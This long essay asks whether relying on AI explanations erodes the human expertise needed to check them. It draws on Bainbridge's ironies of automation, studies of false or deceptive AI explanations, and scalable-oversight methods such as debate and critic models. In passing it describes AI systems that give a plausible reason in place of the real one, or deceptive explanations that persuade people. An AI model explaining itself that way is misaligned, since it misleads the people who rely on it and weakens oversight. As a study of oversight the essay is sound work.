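# Judging AI explanations, and whether reliance on AI erodes the expertise it takes

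## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

People have always learned about complicated things from explanations, and a growing share of those explanations now comes from AI. An AI explanation is an AI system's statement of why something is so, how something works, or what lay behind a decision. AI-mediated understanding is understanding of a subject or system that a person gets mainly through such explanations. The worry is that people who depend on this kind of understanding may slowly lose the knowledge they need to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Versions of this worry appear in industrial psychology, medical education, software engineering and AI safety.

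Suppose an automated system has refused a man's claim for income support, and a caseworker asks the benefits office's AI assistant why. The assistant gives a short, clear answer. The man's income in March was over the limit because he received a lump sum of back pay that month, and the rules count income in the month it arrives. The caseworker has to decide whether that is right. If it is, she tells him so and closes the file, and if it isn't, she should help him appeal.

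The explanation could be wrong in at least two ways. Perhaps the rules in fact spread back pay over the months in which he earned it, and the refusal itself is a mistake. Or perhaps the back-pay rule is real, but the refusal came from a mismatched address and the assistant gave a plausible reason instead of the actual one. The text would read equally well in either case. Checking an explanation means finding out whether it is true and complete, which is different from finding it clear or convincing. A caseworker who has worked out several hundred such claims by hand would probably stop at the words "back pay", while someone who has never done one has no particular reason to stop anywhere. The caseworker has expertise, meaning the knowledge and practised skill in a subject that let a person notice errors there. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong and that one should have rejected.

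### The argument in four steps

1. Checking an AI explanation takes knowledge of the subject.
2. People build and keep that knowledge through unassisted practice, which means doing a task with their own reasoning, including making mistakes and correcting them.
3. People who rely on AI get less unassisted practice.
4. People who know less rely on AI more.

Therefore AI-mediated understanding weakens people's ability to judge it.

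Steps 1 to 3 are enough to conclude that a caseworker who relies on the assistant becomes somewhat worse at catching its errors and stays at that level. Step 4 is needed to conclude that the loss becomes a spiral, in which losing knowledge leads to more reliance and then to further loss. Evidence that caseworkers lose knowledge does not by itself show that the loss makes them rely more on the assistant.

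The claim that checking takes knowledge fails wherever an easy test exists. If the benefits agency publishes a reliable calculator, the caseworker can type in the man's figures and learn whether the refusal was correct without knowing anything about back pay. Engineers seem to sort their work this way already. When Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, one praised the AI for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". This step of the argument therefore assumes that, for a large and important class of explanations, no such test exists or running it takes expertise. Explanations of why a system did something seem likely to belong to this class. The caseworker could not learn from the calculator whether the system refused the claim because of the income or the address.

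The claim about practice covers two problems. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling, as medical writers call it, is the failure to gain a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. *AI In Dental Education* adds a third risk, mis-skilling, in which a person picks up flawed reasoning by accepting incorrect output. A caseworker who is out of practice still remembers that back pay was tricky and might recover the skill after a few weeks of manual claims, but a new recruit may not know to look for errors there.

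Deskilling is much older than AI. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* dates concern about it to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade and, once it was gone, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. It also describes a Polish study in which experienced endoscopists, after they began working with AI, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. Both studies concern how well people work without the tool, but the argument assumes that people also get worse at noticing the tool's mistakes while they still have it. The two probably go together, but a person could forget how to produce an answer and still recognise a bad one.

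Whether reliance on AI reduces practice depends on what people hand over to it. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or an AI, to reduce mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review of the research, also counts tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. A caseworker who writes the income limit on a sticky note has offloaded a number and loses very little practice. If she lets the assistant work out whether the limit applies to this man, she loses practice in the reasoning itself.

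The argument also assumes that AI displaces practice that would otherwise have taken place. Often it does. One Anthropic engineer said that debugging by hand meant reading documents and code that didn't help with the immediate problem but slowly taught them how the system worked, and that this happens much less now that Claude goes straight to the fault. But the 132 staff Anthropic surveyed estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done at all without it, and that work displaced no practice. It is also an open question how far critical engagement, meaning the effort of questioning, testing and correcting what the AI says, can substitute for doing the work.

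In software, at least, a lot of practice is at stake. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave that figure in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said engineers approve the result. At Anthropic, Claude writes 90% of the code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Both companies sell AI coding tools, and nobody has a good figure for the whole industry. In one survey, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Still, an engineer who approves code she did not write is in much the same position as the caseworker.

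The claim that people who know less rely on AI more is the least secure of the four. Some support comes from research on reminders, which let people offload an intention instead of holding it in memory. *Get the unbalance right* lists lower cognitive ability and lower confidence as potential predictors of offloading. It also notes that people tend to offload more than they need to, and do so more if they were previously allowed to, which suggests that habit alone could sustain reliance. But general ability and confidence are not the same as knowledge of a subject, and setting a reminder is quite different from relying on an AI's explanation of benefits law. A caseworker who knows that she lacks expertise might instead be more careful and call a colleague.

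The conclusion can therefore be true of only some people, and of the same person in only some subjects. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes this point about doctors, who may have long general experience and still meet a set of symptoms for which they have no mental template. The caseworker might have fifteen years in housing support and one month in disability claims. Relying on the assistant for disability claims could prevent her from learning them, while her judgement about housing stays sound as long as she does that part of the job herself.

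### Bainbridge and the operators who came first

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic statement of the argument, examined what happens to the people who run an industrial process plant once computers control it. Designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest. In practice, that means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

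Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual.

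Knowledge of the process fades too, because how well people retrieve knowledge depends on how often they use it. The knowledge that lets an operator invent a response to an unfamiliar fault also "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". People who learn it as classroom theory, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. This is nearly the same as the present claim about unassisted practice. The argument also applies to AI explanations, since reading one is much more like sitting in the classroom than running the plant.

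Watching is no easier. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, a company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how the operator should judge whether they are acceptable.

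In her most troubling remark, she reported some concern that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She gave no data for this. If the concern is right, a successful trial may not show that a system will remain safe to supervise. Suppose the benefits office brings in its assistant this year and tests it with caseworkers who have done claims by hand for years, and they catch most of the errors. The same trial with the same software fifteen years later, on staff who have only ever worked with the assistant, could have a quite different result.

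Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. She thought the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. She also thought that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less technically efficient. People who now ask for understandable AI want something similar.

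Not all of this applies to the caseworker. She has days to look into a refusal, where a plant operator may have minutes, so attention and speed are much less of a problem for her. However, she is less likely to find out about mistakes. When an operator makes a bad correction, the process visibly swings, but a man whom the office has wrongly refused may go home, and she will never learn that the explanation was false. This matters a great deal if Bainbridge was right that this sort of knowledge grows through feedback.

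Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her irony to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Anthropic's study of its own staff describes a similar "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may weaken from using it. The engineers disagreed about how much this matters. One was sure that their skills were atrophying but thought they could come back if needed, "and I just don't need them anymore!" Another objected that worrying about getting rusty presumes that coding will someday return to what it was before AI. These are reasonable replies to the worry that people will perform worse without AI. They are weaker replies to the worry that people will be less able to check its work, which lasts as long as somebody is supposed to approve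 that work. One interviewee was far more concerned about oversight than about their own skill set. The engineers were answering their employer under their own names in August 2025, when the models were much weaker than they are now. Their testimony shows that practitioners on both sides take the argument seriously, but not who is right.

### Institutions that run on AI

Bainbridge wrote about a single plant, while Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what happens to people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work. They argue that these systems serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people. A state, for example, needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which has forced it to take some account of what they want.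 If cheaper and better AI replaces people, the systems no longer need them, and deliberate steering gets weaker as well. This doesn't require any AI to rebel, only that firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that officials such as caseworkers interpret and apply the law with some discretion, and that citizens can question them and hold them to account. If AI makes the decisions instead, its reasoning may be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any review that does happen "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". They imagine that citizens could eventually be unable to understand or navigate the rules without AI assistance. They also describe a loop that starts before any automation. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms and individuals invest less in learning it, which makes an AI takeover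 of the task both more likely and more necessary.

If institutions are becoming too complicated for people to follow, an AI that can explain in plain language why a claim failed seems to give people back some of their lost influence, because a person who understands a decision can contest it. Kulveit and colleagues include among their proposals requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans, so that people can still find their own way through law, institutional processes and science. They also propose developing AI delegates that advocate for people's interests. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

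An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false, as the back-pay explanation was. A rule requiring clear reasons for every refusal would have let it through, and if an AI delegate had taken up the man's case, somebody would have had to judge its account too. If the four-step argument is right, the remedy also erodes the expertise it depends on, because the more that people understand their institutions through AI explanations, the fewer of them will have learned the rules by applying them. How bad this is depends on how many people with that experience an office needs, and one may be enough.

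*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The argument about checking assumes much less: an automated system that refuses claims, an assistant that explains the refusals, and a caseworker who no longer works them out herself.

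## Why does checking an explanation take knowledge of the subject?

When a California county refuses someone food aid, it must send a Notice of Action explaining the legal basis. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that this is often the only justification the public sees, because the county may use software that outsiders cannot inspect.

Suppose the caseworker's next client is a legally disabled 45-year-old woman whom the county has turned down. Her income is slightly over the limit, and the county did not deduct her taxi fares to the hospital. The caseworker asks the AI assistant why not. It answers that people under sixty cannot deduct medical expenses, including travel to appointments.

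The assistant's rule is real but incomplete. Clients can deduct medical costs only if they are seniors or legally disabled, and the assistant left out disabled clients, who qualify at any age. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) built a test question for caseworkers around this rule in *LLMs in social services*.

### What a checker does

The caseworker first has to understand the terms. "Deduct" here means that the county subtracts a cost from the woman's income before comparing that income with the limit. Someone who thought it meant paying her back for the fares would not see how the fares relate to the refusal.

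Next she tests the answer's three claims against what she knows. She can confirm the first, that the county left out the fares, from the notice. The second, that travel to hospital counts as a medical expense, is correct. The third, that people under sixty cannot deduct medical expenses, is true of most clients under sixty, so it will probably match her experience. A new recruit who looks up the third claim may find a sentence about age and medical costs and stop there.

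The caseworker also has to notice what is missing from the answer, which is harder because nothing in the text points to it. If she knows that disabled people can claim this deduction at any age, she will catch the mistake in a second or two. Otherwise she could read the answer ten times without seeing a problem, and although the exception is in the state's manual, she would need some reason to look it up.

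Finally, she asks whether another explanation also fits. Perhaps the county's records don't show the woman's disability, or the woman never sent in her receipts, or the official who handled her claim made the same mistake as the assistant. Any of these would produce the same notice, and each calls for a different remedy. To think of them, she needs some familiarity with how benefits offices go wrong, and the manual covers very little of that.

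Research on expertise suggests why experienced people do much of this without effort. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarises classic findings that experts have organised knowledge linking surface features to underlying causes, so they recognise meaningful patterns quickly and often skip step-by-step analysis. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) similarly describes experts as seeing the deep structure of a problem where others see its surface. Someone who understands that the deduction is meant for people with unavoidable health costs would find a rule based on age alone a little odd, even if she had forgotten the exact wording.

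Years in a job don't always produce this kind of knowledge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites long-range political prediction as a field where expertise tends to break down, so a veteran forecaster there may be little better equipped than anyone else to check an explanation.

### Right answers with false reasons

Even with the fares deducted, the woman might still have been a few dollars over the limit. A benefits calculator would then confirm the refusal but not the reason for it. If the caseworker passes on the false reason, the woman may stop keeping her taxi receipts and lose a deduction that might have qualified her next year, when her rent has gone up. The caseworker may also repeat the false rule to other disabled clients.

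*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studied correct AI answers paired with false explanations. The researchers recruited 160 people online, with no particular background, and had them sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group worked alone, and the other three received correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of these three groups saw only the answers, one also saw correct explanations, and one also saw false explanations, which described features of a different style. The false explanations mentioned only things visible in the picture, so participants had to know something about architecture to spot the error and could not find it just by looking harder.

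False explanations did little to put people off the right answers. Participants who saw them classified 86% of the buildings correctly, against 88% for those who saw answers alone. Everyone then described each style in their own words. The descriptions from people who had read false explanations scored 55% on average, against 62% for people who had seen no explanations, a statistically significant difference. So a right answer with a false reason left people with a worse grasp of the subject than a right answer with no reason. The data don't really support the abstract's further claim that false explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. Without the AI, the group that had read false explanations classified 63% of new buildings correctly, against 65% for the answer-only group and 73% for those who had read correct explanations, and neither gap was significant.

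Cabitza et al. (2024) found something similar with logic puzzles, where misleading explanations influenced people even though the advice itself was accurate. They call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI). According to earlier work summarised in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), most people who see a correct decision with a flawed explanation try to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision.

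### Depending on people who know

Nobody can check everything, and philosophers have long argued that nobody should try. In his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig argued that people reasonably believe many things without having the evidence themselves. A smoker who believes that cigarettes cause cancer has usually not seen the data, but he has good reason to think that other people have seen and understood it. Hardwig considered this rational, since someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with worse beliefs. Scientists do the same whenever they use results from outside their speciality.

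On this view the caseworker may be right to believe the assistant if she has good reason to think it reliable about deductions. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks where such reasons come from. In many subjects they are easy to get. When a mechanic fixes a car that wouldn't start, the owner has evidence of the mechanic's skill without knowing anything about engines. Sometimes the evidence comes from a related subject. A layperson can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work.

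Nguyen gives the name "cognitive island" to a subject that lacks both kinds of evidence. On an island, no test of expertise is available to outsiders, and no neighbouring subject with such a test is connected to it. The only people who can recognise an expert there are other experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely candidates, and says that to an untrained eye a good proof in number theory looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. (Number theory fails to be an island if it is linked to something testable, and computers can now check many proofs.)

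Nguyen argues that advice can help some people on a "cognitive island", a subject in which it takes expertise to recognise an expert, although other philosophers have concluded that it is useless there because the novices who need it can't tell whom to ask. A person with moderately good judgement can pick a good adviser and improve, but a person with bad judgement will tend to pick a bad adviser, who makes that judgement worse, and then use it to choose the next one. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith. Because people on an island choose advisers using the abilities they already have, they can't rely on those advisers to correct their bad judgement.

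People appeal against benefits refusals, and California keeps records that pair the agency's original justification with the outcome of the appeal, so an outsider could in principle see how often the justifications hold up. Benefits law is therefore not an island in Nguyen's sense, but a refusal that nobody contests never gets that test. Nguyen calls a subject where tests exist but are obscure or hard to run a "cognitive swamp", and gives high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example. The question of why the county left out this woman's taxi fares seems to belong in that category. An AI assistant adds a difficulty that Nguyen did not discuss, because it answers questions about cars, benefits and ethics in much the same tone. A user who has watched it be right about her car may trust it about things she could never have tested.

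### Judging and doing

The best-known evidence that people need a skill in order to judge it is a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They tested Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them how they thought they had done compared with the others. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that writing a grammatical sentence and recognising one take the same knowledge, so people who lack it make mistakes and can't see that they have made them.

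Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that much of this pattern would appear even if the weakest students judged themselves as well as anyone else. A test score is partly skill and partly luck. Some students at the bottom of any one test had a bad day, so a sensible estimate of their ability will be higher than their score. Some at the top had a good day, so a sensible estimate of theirs will be lower. Most people also rate themselves somewhat above average, whatever their ability. Together, these two effects make the bottom quarter seem very overconfident. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski gave 929 people an intelligence test, analysed the results with methods meant to avoid this artefact, and found little sign of the effect.

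This criticism concerns people's judgments of themselves. It does much less to weaken the claim about judging other people's work, which is the one that matters for checking. In one of the original studies, Kruger and Dunning invited back the students who had done best and worst on a grammar test and had them grade tests that other students had taken. The weak students gave grades that matched the real scores less closely. That comparison doesn't involve self-assessment, and luck in the first test would have made the two groups look more alike. Still, the study was small, and grammar may be an unusually favourable case, since many people can judge some things, such as bread, without being able to make them.

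Checking the assistant's answer about the taxi fares seems more like judging grammar than judging bread. The caseworker needs to know about the exception for disabled people to work out the woman's deduction by hand, and she needs the same knowledge to notice that the assistant left the exception out.

Research on AI also draws on the disputed half of the theory. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that an illusion of competence can hinder people from relying on AI appropriately. That could be true even if the critics are right, as long as the illusion is fairly common at every skill level.

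### Novices and experts facing the same errors

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) compared experts and non-experts at identifying birds. A test divided the 136 participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Everyone then named twelve birds alone, and again after seeing an AI's answer with an explanation. Some saw a sentence about the bird's features and others saw three similar photographs. The AI was wrong about six of the twelve birds.

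Experts who started with the right answer were much more likely than non-experts to keep it when the AI gave wrong advice, with both kinds of explanation. Part of the gap may arise because some of the non-experts' correct first answers must have been guesses, and a person who guessed has no particular reason to hold out. This still roughly fits the argument, since a guess gives a person nothing to check the AI against. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied the subject instead of the people. Their 96 participants judged the same kind of explanation very differently when an AI was classifying familiar handwritten digits and when it was classifying digits in Kannada, an Indian script.

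Chen and colleagues got a weaker result with a looser definition of expertise. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training to judge, with help from GPT-4, whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 80% of the time. The table gives the share of cases people got wrong when the AI was wrong and, as a baseline, the share they got wrong on the same sort of case without AI.

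| What people saw | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 71.8% | 83.9% |

When the AI gave only a verdict, tutors avoided about a third of its errors and non-tutors about a quarter. When it added written reasons, tutors did nearly as badly as non-tutors, and the remaining difference was not significant. But written reasons also made people less likely to reject correct advice, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

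The tutors probably didn't know more, though, since without AI they judged 70% of the cases correctly and the non-tutors 71%. They may have caught more of the AI's errors only because they were readier to disagree with it, as they also overrode correct suggestions more often. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews a good deal of evidence that experts discount AI advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Professional forecasters lose accuracy this way, and experienced radiologists who dismiss AI advice are more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. A caseworker who rejected everything the assistant told her would catch all its errors but be no use as a checker, so a high rate of catching errors is evidence of checking only if the person also accepts most of the correct advice.

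Gosciak and colleagues tested people in nearly the same position as the imagined caseworker. They gave 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food aid to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so the results don't depend much on how good chatbots were in 2025. The suggestions were closer to answers than to full explanations.

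On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those working alone were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5%. The drop on easy questions is the most worrying, because caseworkers got 75% of them right alone but only 30% with a wrong suggestion. More than half of the people who would have known the answer apparently got it wrong because of the suggestion. The comparison included only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy on medium questions fell similarly, from 54% to 22%.

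People can have relevant knowledge without using it to check an AI's suggestions. Caseworkers followed the suggestions about 70% of the time whether the chatbot was good or bad. Their impression of its accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and years of experience made little difference to their scores. These caseworkers were generalists, who help clients with a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% were very familiar with the material, so the study can't show how a food-aid specialist would have done.

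This study also gives some support to Hardwig's case for deference. Caseworkers who saw suggestions scored 70% on average, compared with 49% for those who worked alone. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, though they could have got every answer right by copying it. The caseworkers lacked a way to tell which suggestions to doubt. As long as the chatbot is more accurate than they are, they will make more mistakes by doubting it at random than by trusting it.

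Specialists also miss errors in their own field. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos, and a test in which experts reviewed its ratings after the researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four, the largest error. Experts who failed to flag an error had not necessarily adopted it, since they tended to agree less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings and rarely changed their own ratings in either case.

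Mitchell and colleagues add that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their speciality, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in a new language. These cases may be the hardest to guard against, because the programmer knows enough for the work to feel familiar and has good reason to be confident about programming in general.

### Does an explanation help people catch errors?

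Explanations give a checker more to inspect, but studies disagree on whether they lower overreliance. In Chen and colleagues' study, written reasons raised it, while other studies find that explanations have no effect or that they lower it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that quoted relevant evidence and related it to the AI's verdict on a claim. People who read them accepted wrong advice no more often than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at spotting errors either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that participants found the explanations more helpful than having none.

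Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did find an improvement on difficult mazes when the AI highlighted its proposed route. Anyone can follow a highlighted line and see whether it runs into a wall. But in the case of the woman's taxi fares, the assistant's reasons contain no obvious error, and the caseworker would need to know the rule to see the problem.

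False explanations seem to do more harm to people who know less about the subject, although *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) warns against reading too much into the studies, because most of them measure how accurately a person and an AI perform together. A fall in accuracy could mean that the false explanation confused people about the subject, or only that it changed how much they trusted the AI. The descriptions of architectural styles in Spitzer and colleagues' study are some of the better evidence for confusion, because they show what people thought the reasons were.

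Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 Americans rate statements as true or false on a five-point scale, then showed them feedback from GPT-3, a weak model by today's standards, and let them revise their ratings. Half the feedback was false. A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false news headlines by about 0.7 of a point, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.3. False explanations also changed people's minds more than honest ones did.

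People in the study who rated themselves as better informed about a headline believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as a possible reason and call for a study with a proper test of knowledge. They seem to have missed an error themselves, although each of them was supposed to verify the explanations independently. Flight recorders are orange, but the paper counts as true a sample trivia item saying that an aircraft's black box is black, and it labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is painted bright orange.

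People were less inclined to believe the false headline when the explanation's verdict did not follow from its reasons. A reader can notice that flaw without knowing anything about the topic. But the assistant's answer about the taxi fares would have passed that check, because the refusal follows from the incomplete rule.

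## When can an explanation be checked without expertise?

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but anyone who can read digits can confirm in a minute or two that none repeats in a row, column or box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which a team of engineers takes years to write but anyone can quickly try out.

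If most explanations can be checked without expertise, people could forget how to work things out and still tell good explanations from bad. Checking tools are also improving along with AI, so a caseworker in ten years might know less benefits law than today's caseworkers but catch more mistakes. This is a serious objection to the argument's first step, that checking takes knowledge of the subject.

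Suppose a county asks an AI whether it should stop interviewing food-aid applicants in person. In a ten-page analysis, the AI concludes that phone interviews would save money without increasing mistaken payments, because that happened in three counties that tried them. Any reader can check the arithmetic, but only someone who knows the field would know to ask whether those three counties were typical, or remember a fourth that tried phone interviews and abandoned them. Adopting the policy wouldn't show whether the analysis was right either, since mistaken payments rise and fall for many reasons.

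John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued on the forum LessWrong that puzzles like sudoku give people the wrong intuition about how hard checking is. Computer scientists call a problem NP, roughly, if its solutions are easy to verify, so anyone who learned about checking from such problems saw cases where it was easy by definition. For other problems, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

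Critics replied that nobody needs a method that works for every program, because a person who receives a program too tangled to judge can ask for another. That works only if she can tell that she can't judge it. The assistant's answer about the taxi fares was short and clear, so the caseworker would have had no reason to ask for another.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether verifying is generally easy. If it were, he writes, delegating work would be viable in some deep, general sense. He doubts that it is, because he thinks the ordinary goods in his house have flaws that buyers don't notice. His critics answered that they had claimed only that verifying is *easier* than producing, so a refrigerator's hidden flaws are a counterexample only if building a better refrigerator is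 easier than spotting them. They seem right about that, but it doesn't much help a caseworker who can't check an explanation to know that writing it would have been harder still. She needs to know whether anything can substitute for the knowledge she lacks.

### Trying out a prediction

Many explanations imply a prediction that anyone can check. For example, an AI assistant might tell a caseworker that the office refused a man's claim because back pay pushed his March income over the limit. If so, he should qualify in April, but if the real cause was a mismatched address, the system should refuse him again. The caseworker can file a new claim in April and see what happens, even if she doesn't know the rules.

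The test works because the two explanations predict different results, but she can't tell what April's result rules out until she thinks of the address. Approval in April also wouldn't show that the office was right about March. If the rules spread back pay over the months in which he earned it, he is still owed a month's money.

A trial also covers only what the person tries. A visitor to a website can see that it loads and shows photographs, but not that it stores passwords unprotected. Other trials take too long, such as testing Wei's example claim that the best diet is bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to state but years to test.

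### Evidence about the source

A person who can't test a claim can still ask about whoever made it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a layperson might decide which of two disagreeing apparent experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified assessors have rated them (including through degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their track records.

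Goldman thought that laypeople who couldn't follow a technical argument might still notice when one expert kept answering the other's objections and got no answer in return. But he worried that a quick, smooth reply could be a matter of style. That worry is much greater with AI, because a chatbot replies smoothly to nearly everything. A caseworker using a chatbot also usually hears only one explanation, with no rival to compare it with.

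Agreement among experts is weak evidence unless they reached their views independently. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru tells them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Asking three chatbots about the taxi fares is better than that, but perhaps not by as much as it seems, because their makers trained them on a lot of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

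A benchmark score is the closest thing an AI has to a degree. Passing a bar exam is some evidence that a model knows law, but the exam probably had no questions on food-aid deductions in California. Human credentials can also mislead. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or than chance.

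Interests are probably the easiest of the five for an outsider to understand. The caseworker knows that the county chose the assistant and might prefer fewer appeals. That gives her reason to be a little suspicious of every explanation of a refusal, but it doesn't help her pick out the false one.

Goldman thought track records might be the layperson's best evidence. Someone who can't follow the astronomy behind an eclipse forecast can still see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Caseworkers can't check answers about benefits law by simple observation, but the office could send every fiftieth answer from the assistant to a specialist and publish the share that was right. One specialist could do this for hundreds of caseworkers.

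I expect a track record to be the most useful of the five in an office, but it describes only the average answer. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the caseworker asks it forty questions a week, she should expect about two wrong answers a week without knowing which ones they are. A record of verdicts also doesn't show when a correct verdict came with false reasons. And the record goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model.

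Someone has to keep a record of an AI's accuracy, because the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study could hardly tell how accurate their chatbot had been.

Some philosophers object that using Goldman's evidence well itself takes expertise, for instance to know which licences mean anything. This is often true of credentials and arguments, but much less so of a predicted eclipse, which a layperson can check by watching for it.

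### A second AI as critic

A second AI could help with the hardest part of checking the taxi-fare answer, which was noticing that something was missing. If it told the caseworker that the age rule might not apply to disabled clients, she could find the exception in the state's manual within minutes. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, makes the same point about code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argues that people are bad at finding bugs, but that they can judge a possible bug much more easily once somebody has pointed it out.

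In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues simply let people chat with an unreliable AI model while answering hard exam questions outside their expertise, or questions about long passages they had too little time to read. The participants did substantially better than the model did alone and better than they did without it, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. However, every question had one right answer among a few options, and a policy analysis is much less clear-cut.

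In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. But those judges could have understood the stories if they had been given them, and a quotation could settle the point. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges. They did better with debate than answering alone when they were missing a text, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden from them. A caseworker who lacks expertise could be in either position, depending on whether a sentence in the manual would settle her question.

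Later work is closer to everyday use. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that people judging disputed factual claims about COVID-19 improved their accuracy by about 10% with two debating AIs, compared with a single AI adviser. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied too much on an AI fact-checking assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and that their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. A critic probably helps most when it points the caseworker to a page in the manual and leaves the conclusion to her.

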